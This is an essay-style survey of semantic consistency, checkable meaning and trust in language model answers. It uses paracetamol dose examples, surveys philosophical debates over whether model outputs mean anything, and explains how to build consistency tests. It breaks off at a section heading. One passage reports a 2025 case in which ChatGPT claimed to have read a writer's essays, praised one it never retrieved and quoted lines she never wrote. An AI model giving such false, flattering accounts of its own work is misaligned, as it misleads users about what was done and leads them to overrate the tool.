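# Semantic Consistency and Checkable Meaning in Language Model Outputs as a Condition for Trust

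## Why consistency and checkable meaning are said to be needed for trust

A large language model is semantically consistent if its answers agree in meaning when the questions have the same meaning or are logically related. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. People ask them medical, legal and financial questions, and researchers disagree about what would justify relying on the answers. Some hold that nobody can reasonably trust a model unless it is consistent and its answers are definite enough to check. Many of these researchers want programs that reason by explicit logical rules to supply what the model lacks. Others think a good record of correct answers is enough.

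### One question in four wordings

Paracetamol is a common painkiller, usually sold in 500 mg tablets. The limit for adults in the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, the British health service's page for patients, is 8 such tablets in 24 hours. Someone who wants that number from a model could ask for it in at least four ways:

- Plain: what is the largest number of 500 mg paracetamol tablets that an adult may take in 24 hours?
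- Reworded: over 24 hours, how many 500 mg tablets of paracetamol can an adult have at the very most?
- Negated: what is the smallest number of 500 mg paracetamol tablets that an adult may not take in 24 hours?
- As a claim to judge: true or false, an adult may take ten 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours.

The correct answers are 8, 8, 9 and "false". Here are four sets of answers that a model might give, all invented for illustration.

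| Plain | Reworded | Negated | Ten tablets allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 9 | false | no contradiction, all correct |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | false | the reworded answer contradicts the plain and negated ones |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | true | the last answer contradicts the other three |
| 12 | 12 | 13 | true | no contradiction, all wrong |

The third row is worrying because the model gives the right limit three times and then approves an overdose. A patient who asks only once could get either answer, depending on how they phrase the question. The fourth row shows a different problem, which comparing the answers with one another would never expose.

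### Why nothing forces the answers to agree

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how the network converts the text so far into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and returns a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

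Suppose a language model, asked for the paracetamol tablet limit, samples "8" nine times in ten. Four independent runs of the same question will all give 8 with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Always choosing the most probable token would remove this randomness, but rewording the question could change the probabilities, and "6" might then be the most probable answer. Training on text that mostly agrees about paracetamol makes consistent answers likely. However, no step in generating an answer compares it with an earlier one, and in a new conversation the earlier answer is not part of the input.

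*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that models give of their own answers, notes that identical inputs can yield different outputs and that removing a comma can change the result. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six chatbots, in their free versions from summer 2025, the same questions about antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. When one person asked one chatbot the same question three times, the gap between the highest and lowest recommended daily doses ranged from zero to 1000 percent of the lowest, an elevenfold difference at the top end. These were hard cases, in which experts often give a range, but the investigators judged the spread far beyond what a clinic could accept and attributed it to the probabilistic way in which the models generate text.

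### What the terms mean

One statement entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is true. "The limit is 8 tablets" entails "six tablets are within the limit". The second does not entail the first, because six tablets would also be within a limit of 7. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and a self-contradiction is a pair of such statements from the same model. Two statements are equivalent if each entails the other. For 500 mg tablets, "at most 8 tablets" and "at most 4 grams" set the same limit. Answers can therefore be worded quite differently without contradicting each other.

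*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found no commonly agreed definition of "consistency". In the narrow sense it reports, semantic consistency means that f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same, where f(X) is the model's answer to X. It lists negational consistency separately, which requires a model that accepts a statement to reject its negation. A patient needs consistent answers to all four wordings of the paracetamol question. The narrow sense covers only the first two, so the patient needs the broad sense, which also covers logically related questions.

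Accuracy is the share of answers that are true or, for a single answer, whether it is true. An answer is checkable if its content is definite enough for a person or a program to determine whether it is true or whether it follows from stated premises.

An answer can be consistent, accurate or checkable without being the other two. A model that replies "a moderate number of tablets" however the question is worded is consistent, but it never gives the limit, and its answer is too vague to check. Another model might tell a man who has forgotten how many tablets he took yesterday that he stayed within the limit. This happens to be true, but no one can now check it, and the model says the opposite when he rewords the question. A third model that answers "10" on Monday and "12" on Tuesday contradicts itself and is wrong both times, but anyone with the packet can check its answers in seconds.

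Stable accuracy scores can easily hide inconsistent answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered the same 335 questions five times and scored between 60 and 62 percent each time. Only 67 to 79 percent of its responses stayed the same from one attempt to the next, but gains on some questions offset losses on others.

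Consistency and truth are only partly independent. True statements never contradict one another, so if a model's answers do, at least one of them is false. A reader can recognize this without knowing the correct dose, which I think explains much of the appeal of consistency as a test.

### The claim, and the diagnosis of 2023

The claim is that consistency and checkable meaning are necessary for trust. A doctor who acts on an answer has to know what it commits her to, be able to count on the same advice tomorrow, and have some way to catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. Novikova and colleagues call consistency a prerequisite for using models in high-stakes work, but note that a consistent model may still be wrong. The argument does not require consistency to be sufficient for trust, and the fourth row of the table shows why it is not.

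A fuller version came from Doug Lenat, who spent four decades on Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense rules, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argued that training makes a model's output plausible without making it correct, and called the models of the day "untrustworthy, unstable and brittle". Each word came with examples:

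- Untrustworthy: a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer and got a reference to an article that did not exist, complete with a real journal and the names of real contributors to it. A court had also sanctioned lawyers for citing six nonexistent cases from ChatGPT.
- Unstable: the behaviour of models on a task such as telling prime numbers from composite ones changed from one month to the next.
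- Brittle: ChatGPT correctly stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then replied that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

The Romeo case is a pure failure of entailment. Like the rest of the list, it is old, so it is weak evidence about a model of late 2026. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote that the diagnosis had continued to prove true, but they asserted this more than they tested it. Hambrick and colleagues offer some evidence from 2025, with mixed results. One of the six sources they could trace from Claude was invented, while all the sources from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, were real.

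Lenat and Marcus also listed 16 capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Four are relevant to whether trust requires consistency and checkable meaning, while many of the others, such as speed or skill with analogies, have little to do with it.

Explanation means that the system can trace its reasoning for an answer back to basic facts whose sources are known. For the tablet limit, a chain of "why?" questions should end at the official guidance. Deduction includes drawing the conclusions that people would draw and recognising when one statement blatantly contradicts another. Tudor and colleagues add a separate requirement that a system's builders can state explicitly which combinations of claims it must never accept.

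The requirement about quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", concerns sentences whose grammar doesn't show their logical structure. Lenat and Marcus compare "every Swede has a king" with "every Swede has a mother". All Swedes have the same king, but they don't all have the same mother. "Every adult has a maximum dose" can be read in either way. It can mean that one dose is the maximum for all adults (∃d ∀a, "there is a dose d such that for every adult a…") or that each adult has a maximum, perhaps a different one (∀a ∃d). The sentence can't be checked until it is clear which reading is meant.

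The difference matters in practice because the 8-tablet limit does not hold for everyone. NHS Frimley ICB's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults?* (2025), a safety message from a local health body, sets the daily maximum at 2 grams, or four tablets, for adults who weigh 40 kg or less. Lenat and Marcus call this feature of ordinary knowledge defeasibility, meaning that most rules hold by default but new information can overturn a conclusion. A model that answers "8" for adults in general and "4" once it learns that the patient weighs 40 kg has answered correctly both times, so a consistency test that counted the change as a contradiction would give the better model a lower score.

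Marcus has since kept to his main argument. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that networks which compute probabilities over outcomes can always produce one that breaks a rule, so reliable reasoning needs a separate logical component. They call such hybrid systems "likely necessary" for progress, though not sufficient, and say they are no magic solution for trustworthiness. Their inference is weak because a process with no guarantee may still fail too rarely to matter, and how often models fail has to be measured.

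### Trust on the record

The rival view's philosophical form is computational reliabilism, which descends from Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a person is justified in accepting a program's output for a task if and only if the program is reliable for that task. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of an espresso machine: if the machine is reliable, a good cup is a reason to expect another tomorrow, without anyone having to open the machine, but if it is unreliable, the good cup was luck.

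Durán, the view's main defender, says in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that reliability is more than a track record, and that accuracy alone is not enough for trust. He gives the example of two computer scientists who trained a network on some 1,850 ID photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95 percent accuracy. Durán denies that this result justifies believing that a given person is a criminal, because facial traits are no basis for such a belief. He wants further indicators of reliability, including sound methods, expert judgement and the scrutiny of a scientific community.

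Queloz and Beckmann press the objection further, against people who care only about results. In their example, a doctor has a model that scores 95 percent on a diagnostic benchmark and a patient with a puzzling disease. She cannot tell from the score whether this case is among the 5 percent the model gets wrong. She could look up the model's record on similar cases, but to know which cases are similar she would need to know what the disease is, which is what she is trying to find out. It is also hard in practice to establish conclusively whether a system or a human expert is more reliable, as *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out.

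These objections are strongest for unusual cases. Thousands of people ask about the tablet limit in much the same form, so a long and well-measured record would be a good reason to rely on a model for that question. The two camps also disagree less than it seems, since a record can include more than correct answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict failure as parts of reliability, and warns that greater capability does not automatically improve them. The camps still disagree about whether every trustworthy answer must be consistent and checkable, or whether consistency and checkability are evidence that a strong enough record could outweigh.

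### Three questions to ask of a model

Trust is said to require that an output mean something definite. Some philosophers doubt that an output means anything by itself, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that it has only an "ersatz" meaning that readers attribute to it. The phrase "a moderate number of tablets" is not definite for a simpler reason, which is that no reader could say what would make it false.

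A model's answer should stay consistent when the question is reworded, negated or asked again. It should change when relevant facts change, for example if the patient in a medical question turns out to weigh 40 kg.

Checking a model's output requires a standard outside the model. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, researchers instructed a model to follow a written protocol for tacrolimus, a drug for transplant patients, so they could check its doses against that protocol. With improved instructions, nearly 92 percent of the outputs followed the protocol. The researchers measured consistency separately and found that 183 of 211 repeated cases produced identical outputs. Agreement with the protocol does not establish that the protocol suits the patient.

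## Whether a model's output has a meaning that can be checked

To check a model's answer against the NHS page, a reader must first decide what the answer means. This is easy for "the limit is 8 tablets", but philosophers disagree about whether a model's sentences mean anything, and about what would give them one meaning rather than another. If an answer has no definite meaning, it is neither true nor false, and it cannot contradict another answer.

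### Words without contact with the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. A computer handles symbols by their form alone and people interpret the results, so how could the symbols mean anything apart from what people read into them? *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) traces the problem from Harnad to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks or bytes, lacks the link between form and what people use that form to communicate.

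Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that argument but summarize its best-known example, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people talking on land and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus had to find a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help, because it knows each word only through other words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

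In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) side with the sceptics. They argue that models do so well because they get around the grounding problem without solving it. People have already tied the word "Paris" to the city by going there, studying maps and correcting one another, and their writing preserves those ties. A model recombines that writing, and a reader interprets the result.

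They put this in mathematical form by comparing two routes from a person's situation, h, to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a well-informed person consults reliable texts and interprets them as a set of claims, P_human(h). On the model's route, the person types a prompt, the model returns a string of text, and the person reads the string as a set of claims, P_AI(h). The answer passes if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the human route would also yield every claim in the answer. The test checks whether claims are supported, not whether they are true, so a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna fails it by giving a customer correct programming advice that nothing in the company's support material backs.

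Floridi and colleagues would not change their verdict if the model had a camera or a robot arm, because it would still process representations of the world rather than experience it. A critic could object that much the same is true of a brain that receives signals from a retina. Floridi and colleagues allow that the question remains contentious for future machines.

### The argument from intentions

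*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, starts from ambiguity. The argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

It follows that what models produce is meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that the thing in the window is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If that is right, her intention settled which "bat" she used, even though her listeners had good reason to choose the other reading, which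 would have made her statement true.

Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," Maya may have been wearing her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight, she may have been wearing hers to see Maya, and with a suitable story Maya could even be wearing Sita's. "Malik is quite tall" doesn't specify whom Malik is being compared with. Malik is five and stands 130 cm, against an average of 102 to 109 cm for boys his age, a figure that Hattiangadi and Schoubye credit to ChatGPT. The sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-olds and false if it compares him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can determine which of these claims the sentence makes.

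They argue that the problem also affects sentences with no ambiguous word, because the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages and so carry no meaning in themselves. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. So a speaker has to be using one set of conventions rather than another. She can't make words mean whatever she likes, and she needn't consciously think about which conventions she is using. It is enough that one of her concepts, such as her concept of the flying mammal, explains why she says "bat".

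The second premise is based on how models work. Tokens often fail to match units of meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so in their view nothing in the network indicates that its numbers stand for language. Training rewards predicting the next token, so they say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. They also note that a model's random draws can produce incompatible answers to the same question, whereas when Sita chooses between several ways of wording an answer, all of them express the same claim.

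Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that chatbots can still be useful, because readers supply an "ersatz meaning". They treat the text as if a competent English speaker had produced it, much as someone might read a sentence in a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model returns "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about whether the output contains the word for the animal or the word for the sports equipment. The reader assumes the animal because that reading answers the question and the other would be obviously false. She can therefore learn something true from the output even though, strictly speaking, it has no meaning.

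### Meaning from convention

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack the intentions that philosophers associate with meaning. But they call meaning "a low bar" and deny that it requires such intentions, even in people.

Stone and Stojnić first draw evidence from slips of the tongue. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may instead say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She did not intend to say "rats", but her statement is still false, and she would lose the point in a trivia contest. They argue that what she said depends on which word the machinery of speech selected and whether that word traces back through earlier speakers to the occasion when someone coined it. If it does, it has its conventional meaning. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves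 in chess although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

A medical example is meant to show what the intention theory gets wrong. Dr. X wants the nurse to give Mary, in Room 9, her medication at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, points to the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped at 4 pm, an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at 7 pm and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. If meaning had to match intention closely, the doctor would have given no instruction.

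Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse determine what a pronoun refers to, even though this seems to depend on what the speaker has in mind. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the second event is a result of the first, and to Stanley if the sentence draws a parallel between the two. They also cite "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers can easily guess that "her" should be Thatcher, yet they hear a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her". Knowing what the speaker meant does not remove the mistake, which suggests that a rule determines what the pronoun refers to.

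Such rules may still leave a reader with a few possible readings when she needs one. The sentence about Phil still has two, which Stone and Stojnić treat as two different logical forms. They do not explain what would give a chatbot's sentence one form rather than the other when the surrounding text fits both. They also note that stressing "her" makes the Thatcher reading available, but plain text on a screen often doesn't mark stress.

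Stone and Stojnić have a better answer about the word "bat" than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. The claim that a model encodes both senses in the same vector, or list of numbers, is true only where text enters the network. Later layers recalculate each word's vector from the words around it, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that these vectors separate a word's different senses. This removes one argument for the second premise but does not refute it, because a model could tell two senses apart without intending one of them. Sita's mistake about the window does not decide between the two theories either. She selected the word for the animal, so both predict that she said something false.

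### Meaning from history, inference and copying

Other philosophers look for meaning in the history of words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a logic student, Luke, who texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem. Although that false sentence is all Luke has ever read about Peano, his word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.

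Models learn from sentences with the same kind of history, so their words may refer to Peano or to apples even though the models have no experience of either. Whether the words do refer depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must intend to borrow a word's reference in order to borrow it. In an example they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor. Stone and Stojnić answer that the aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling, so the example does not show that intentions preserve the meaning of the original name.

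Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a bolder version that doesn't require an intention to borrow. They propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant cause of a body of information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer caused most of the data associated with that name, a model that gives another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. More recently, Cappelen and Dever have argued that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

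Rhee focuses on what users can check. Nobody can inspect the link between another person's word and the thing it stands for, so people rely on public signs, such as whether the speaker can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept a correction, and keep talking about the same city. Rhee thinks models may have at most a derivative kind of reference, but follow-up questions can still show which city an answer is about.

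Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, and not mainly from a link to objects. "Justice" has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" could not have one. "Postage stamp" would still apply if stamps were made of glass or existed only online, because a stamp is defined by its place among other concepts: people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. If a model's internal states stand in the right relations to one another, the model has captured part of the meaning. Research is needed to find out whether they do, since the way the model was trained cannot settle the question.

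Logical words are the natural test case. The word "and" plausibly gets its meaning from two rules. One may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and one may infer either part from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical component called an AND-gate follows the same pattern, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Those numbers might stand for true and false, or equally for high and low voltage. The pattern expresses "and" only if claims fill the places of A and B, and they hold that a model has no claims to put there. But this assumes what is in dispute, since Piantadosi and Hill would say that the other words in the sentence have roles too, and that the whole network of roles supplies the content.

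If a word's meaning is its inferential role, then a model must use the word fairly consistently to mean anything by it. Suppose a model says that the limit is 8 tablets and then approves 10. It has not used "limit" as other people do, to rule out higher numbers. A few such lapses would not show that the word is meaningless in the model's output, since people also contradict themselves. But if the lapses were frequent enough, it would be doubtful whether the model had said anything about a limit at all.

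The remaining account treats a model as something like a library. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) distinguishes basic meaning, which an author gives to an original text, from derivative meaning, which copies of that text have. Text that nobody has written before is harder for this account to explain. A program that picked words one at a time, according to how common they are, could produce meaningful words but not meaningful sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models can produce long stretches of new text with derivative meaning. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report the argument, this is because the models are built to be sensitive to whether people could understand the result.

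Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means. But a copier preserves her text, whereas a model changes its input. They pose a dilemma about what understanding a model's new sentence requires. If a reader only has to interpret the words by the conventions of some language, the sentence has only ersatz meaning. If the reader has to work out what the producer meant, they can't, because the model meant nothing by the sentence.

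They add a thought experiment in which English keeps its grammar and word patterns but all its words mean something else. A model trained on that language would end up the same as one trained on ordinary English, so they conclude that it is sensitive to statistics and not to meaning. But a photocopier would also fail this test, and they grant that photocopies have meaning. The objection that models alter the text is stronger.

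New names pose another problem for the library view. Stone and Stojnić discuss a case in which Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" and a biography that fits Robespierre. No earlier text used that name for him, so GPT-4 had no existing use to copy, and Lederman and Mahowald infer that the name could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They argue that if a forgetful friend wrote the same biography while trying to describe Paul Barras, another figure of the French Revolution, it would still be about Robespierre because it fits him.

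### Looking for structure inside a model

Thought experiments alone can't settle this question. In a reply reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researcher Ellie Pavlick argues that studies of models' internal states should settle whether the models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for a record of which word plays which role, one kind of structure that any definite reading needs.

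"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. If a network represented a sentence by simply adding up one vector per word, the two would come out identical. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks instead pair each word with a role, such as subject or object. Their formula for the vector of a whole sentence is

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers for each word-role pair. W and b convert the sum of these grids into a vector of the size the network uses.

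The researchers fitted this formula to a network's own vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's output and let the network continue. If it still gave the right answers, the formula had captured what the network needed to produce them. They found such structure in seven language models with public weights. They tested one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of transforming an English sentence. On every task, accuracy with the substituted vectors stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's original accuracy.

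The researchers also edited the separate parts to test whether the model uses them, since a good fit alone would not show this. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the contribution of "3" and added that of "8", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked about 98 percent of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model usually continued as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the success rate averaged 90 percent. The formula also worked for pairings of word and role that the researchers had left out when fitting it, although on arithmetic it was not clearly better than chance.

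This is good evidence that the model keeps track of who did what to whom and uses that record, rather than storing only loose associations between words. The match is imperfect, and McCoy and colleagues describe such networks as approximately but not exactly symbolic. An orderly record also did not guarantee good reasoning. GPT-OSS solved only 76 percent of the syllogisms, and the formula reproduced roughly that level of performance.

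The study provides little evidence on whether meaning stays stable when a question changes. The researchers chose the roles in advance and used short, formulaic inputs. They did not compare the vectors for two differently worded questions with the same meaning, or track an ambiguous word such as "bat" from one answer to the next. A record that puts "dogs" in the object position also does not show that the word refers to dogs. The result favors Piantadosi and Hill's position, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that structure is not the same as intention.

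### Settling the reading before checking the answer

For someone checking an answer, these theories differ less than their conclusions suggest. Under each of them, she can read the sentence as a competent English reader would and compare it with a source. Even if the sentence expresses no claim, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye think, she can test the claim she reads into it. The theories do differ on what resolves an ambiguity and who vouches for the resulting claim.

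| View | What settles the sense of "bat" | Who answers for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing in the output, so the reader chooses | Not the model, which asserts nothing |
| Stone and Stojnić | The word that the model's processing selected | A separate question from what the sentence means |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The history of the word, though both senses have one | Left open |
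| Cappelen and Dever | The main cause of the relevant training data | The chatbot, as a speaker |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Links to other concepts, such as wings or cricket | Left open |
| Lederman and Mahowald | The conventions of the human texts behind it | Not the model, if it works like a library |
| Floridi and colleagues | The user who interprets the text | Designers, operators and users |

Suppose a model answers, "An adult may take eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets a day." This agrees with the NHS limit if "a day" means any period of 24 hours, but not if it means a calendar day. Under the calendar reading, someone could take eight tablets between noon and midnight and four more before the next noon, which makes twelve in 24 hours. Someone has to choose between the two readings before the answer can be checked against the NHS page, and anyone who translates the sentence into logic has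 to make the same choice.

A checker should write down how she interprets "a day" before she looks up the limit. If she chooses whichever interpretation makes the answer correct, the answer has no chance to fail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend the interpretation most likely to benefit the reader, for example by giving her true beliefs, which is sensible advice for learning from a chatbot but poor advice for testing one. A checker should also settle on interpretations before comparing two answers, because "Malik is quite tall" and "Malik is short" contradict each other only if both compare him with the same group.

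She could also ask the model what it meant by "a day". If Cappelen and Dever are right, the reply may report what the model had in mind. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model had nothing in mind, and the reply is more text to interpret. It is safer to put the definition into the question and ask again, because that works on either theory.

Sometimes the question is ambiguous because it leaves out a fact about the person asking. Floridi and colleagues have a strict rule for such cases. Let c be the prompt, and consider every situation h in which someone might have typed it. A safe answer contains only the claims that hold in all of those situations:

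safe(c) = ⋂ P_human(h), taken over every h that leads to c

Suppose two adults ask how many tablets they may take in 24 hours. One weighs 70 kg and has a limit of eight, and the other weighs 40 kg and has a limit of four. "Four is within your limit" and "nine is too many" are true for both, but "you may take eight" is true only for the first. Under this rule, the model should keep to claims that both can rely on, or ask for the person's weight.

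Only Cappelen and Dever's theory makes the chatbot itself a speaker that could be answerable for what it says. Floridi and colleagues place all responsibility on people, since a model cannot defend a claim or be called to account for it. Their example of a failed answer is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, for which the airline was held liable. A user therefore needs to know which person or company will take responsibility for an answer, and she cannot learn that from a theory of meaning.

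### Why true answers can still mislead

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbot output is meaningful, but they warn that this is little reason to trust it. Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it said it would judge them by reading them "the same way an editor or agent would". It then praised an essay that it had not retrieved, and later quoted lines that she had never written. A critic who calls those quotations false has to assume that the sentences made claims about her essays. Their meaning lets the critic check those claims, but it does not make the chatbot's claims any more likely to be true.

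Making every sentence true would not be enough either. Fact-checkers usually separate facts from opinions, so they would not assess the remark that an essay is "stunning". Stone and Stojnić think that even if a later system could judge prose and really admired the essay, its gushing would still be manipulative, because it leads people to overrate the tool and keep using it. They make the same complaint about ChatGPT's unrequested offer to write Guinzburg's letter to the agent. One conversation from 2025 cannot show how often current models behave like this, but the objection does not depend on how often they do.

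## How to build a test of consistency

Building a consistency test takes six steps: choose a relation between questions, write the variants, check that they keep the meaning, hold the model's settings constant, decide when two answers count as the same, and score the results. A mistake at any step can create apparent contradictions or hide real ones.

### Choosing the relation

The relation between the questions determines which answers would contradict each other.

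| Relation | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What is the largest number of 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult may take in 24 hours?" / "Over 24 hours, how many can an adult have at the very most?" | Gives the same number |
| Negation | "Is it true that ten tablets is within the limit?" / "Is it true that ten tablets is not within the limit?" | Says yes to exactly one |
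| Contraposition | "If a dose is within the limit, is it at most 8 tablets?" / "If a dose is more than 8 tablets, is it over the limit?" | Gives the same answer to both |
| Claim and complement | "How probable is it that this patient took more than 8 tablets?" / "How probable is it that this patient took 8 or fewer?" | Gives probabilities that sum to 1 |
| Transitivity | "Is a Golden Retriever a dog?" / "Is every dog a mammal?" / "Is a Golden Retriever a mammal?" | Says yes to the third if it says yes to the first two |
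| Repetition | The same question, word for word, in a new conversation | Gives the same answer |

Contraposition swaps the two halves of an "if" sentence and negates both. It is safe only for rules without exceptions. "If someone is an adult, the limit is 8 tablets" is a fair rule of thumb, but its contrapositive, "if the limit is not 8 tablets, the person is not an adult", is false for an adult who weighs 40 kg, whose limit is lower.

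The transitivity example comes from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026). A model can pass such a test trivially by rejecting a premise. If it denies that every dog is a mammal, nothing it says about retrievers will break the rule. The tester should therefore also report how often the model accepted both premises.

For a claim and its complement, Imel and Qin (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, define the discrepancy as

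δ = q(claim) + q(complement) − 1

where q is the probability that the model reports. They take the absolute value of δ for each pair before averaging, since otherwise errors of +0.2 and −0.2 would cancel. The two claims must cover every possibility without overlapping. "The token is red" and "the token is blue" qualify only if the token has to be one or the other.

A model that always answers 0.5 gets a perfect score on this test, but its answers give the user no information. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar loophole in tests that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Sometimes neither a claim nor its negation follows, so these tests penalize a model only when the numbers it gives the two add up to more than 1. A model that gives 0.1 to both therefore has no violations. The remedy is to report the sum as well, which measures how far the model commits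 to an answer.

### Writing the variants

Small wording choices can spoil a variant. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", which people can hear as a leading question. The word "not" must also apply to the intended part of the sentence. "Every adult may not take ten tablets" can mean that no adult may take ten or only that some adults may not. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) therefore checked each negated question in its benchmark for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation.

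In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe how such mistakes ruined the first version of their benchmark, which they withdrew after review. The benchmark tests whether models that grade other models' output ("judges") keep their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. One template had reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. The correct candidate also came first in every comparison, so a judge that always chose the first candidate looked perfect. The new version shows each pair in both orders.

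The clinical study by Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, shows the whole procedure at work. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a set about diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question in ten ways and left the answer options alone:

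- expanding abbreviations, or introducing them
- turning clinical terms into everyday words, or the reverse
- reordering the sentence, or making it passive
- reframing the question
- changing the documentation style or the format
- trimming redundant words

The instructions told GPT-4o-mini not to change numbers, negations, timing, severity, doses or the affected side of the body, and to leave the text as it was if it could not make a change safely. When a variant was too close to the original or to another variant, the researchers had the model try again, at most three times. Some of the 2,000 variants may therefore have been nearly identical to their originals, which would make the models being tested look more stable than they are.

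### Confirming that the variants keep the meaning

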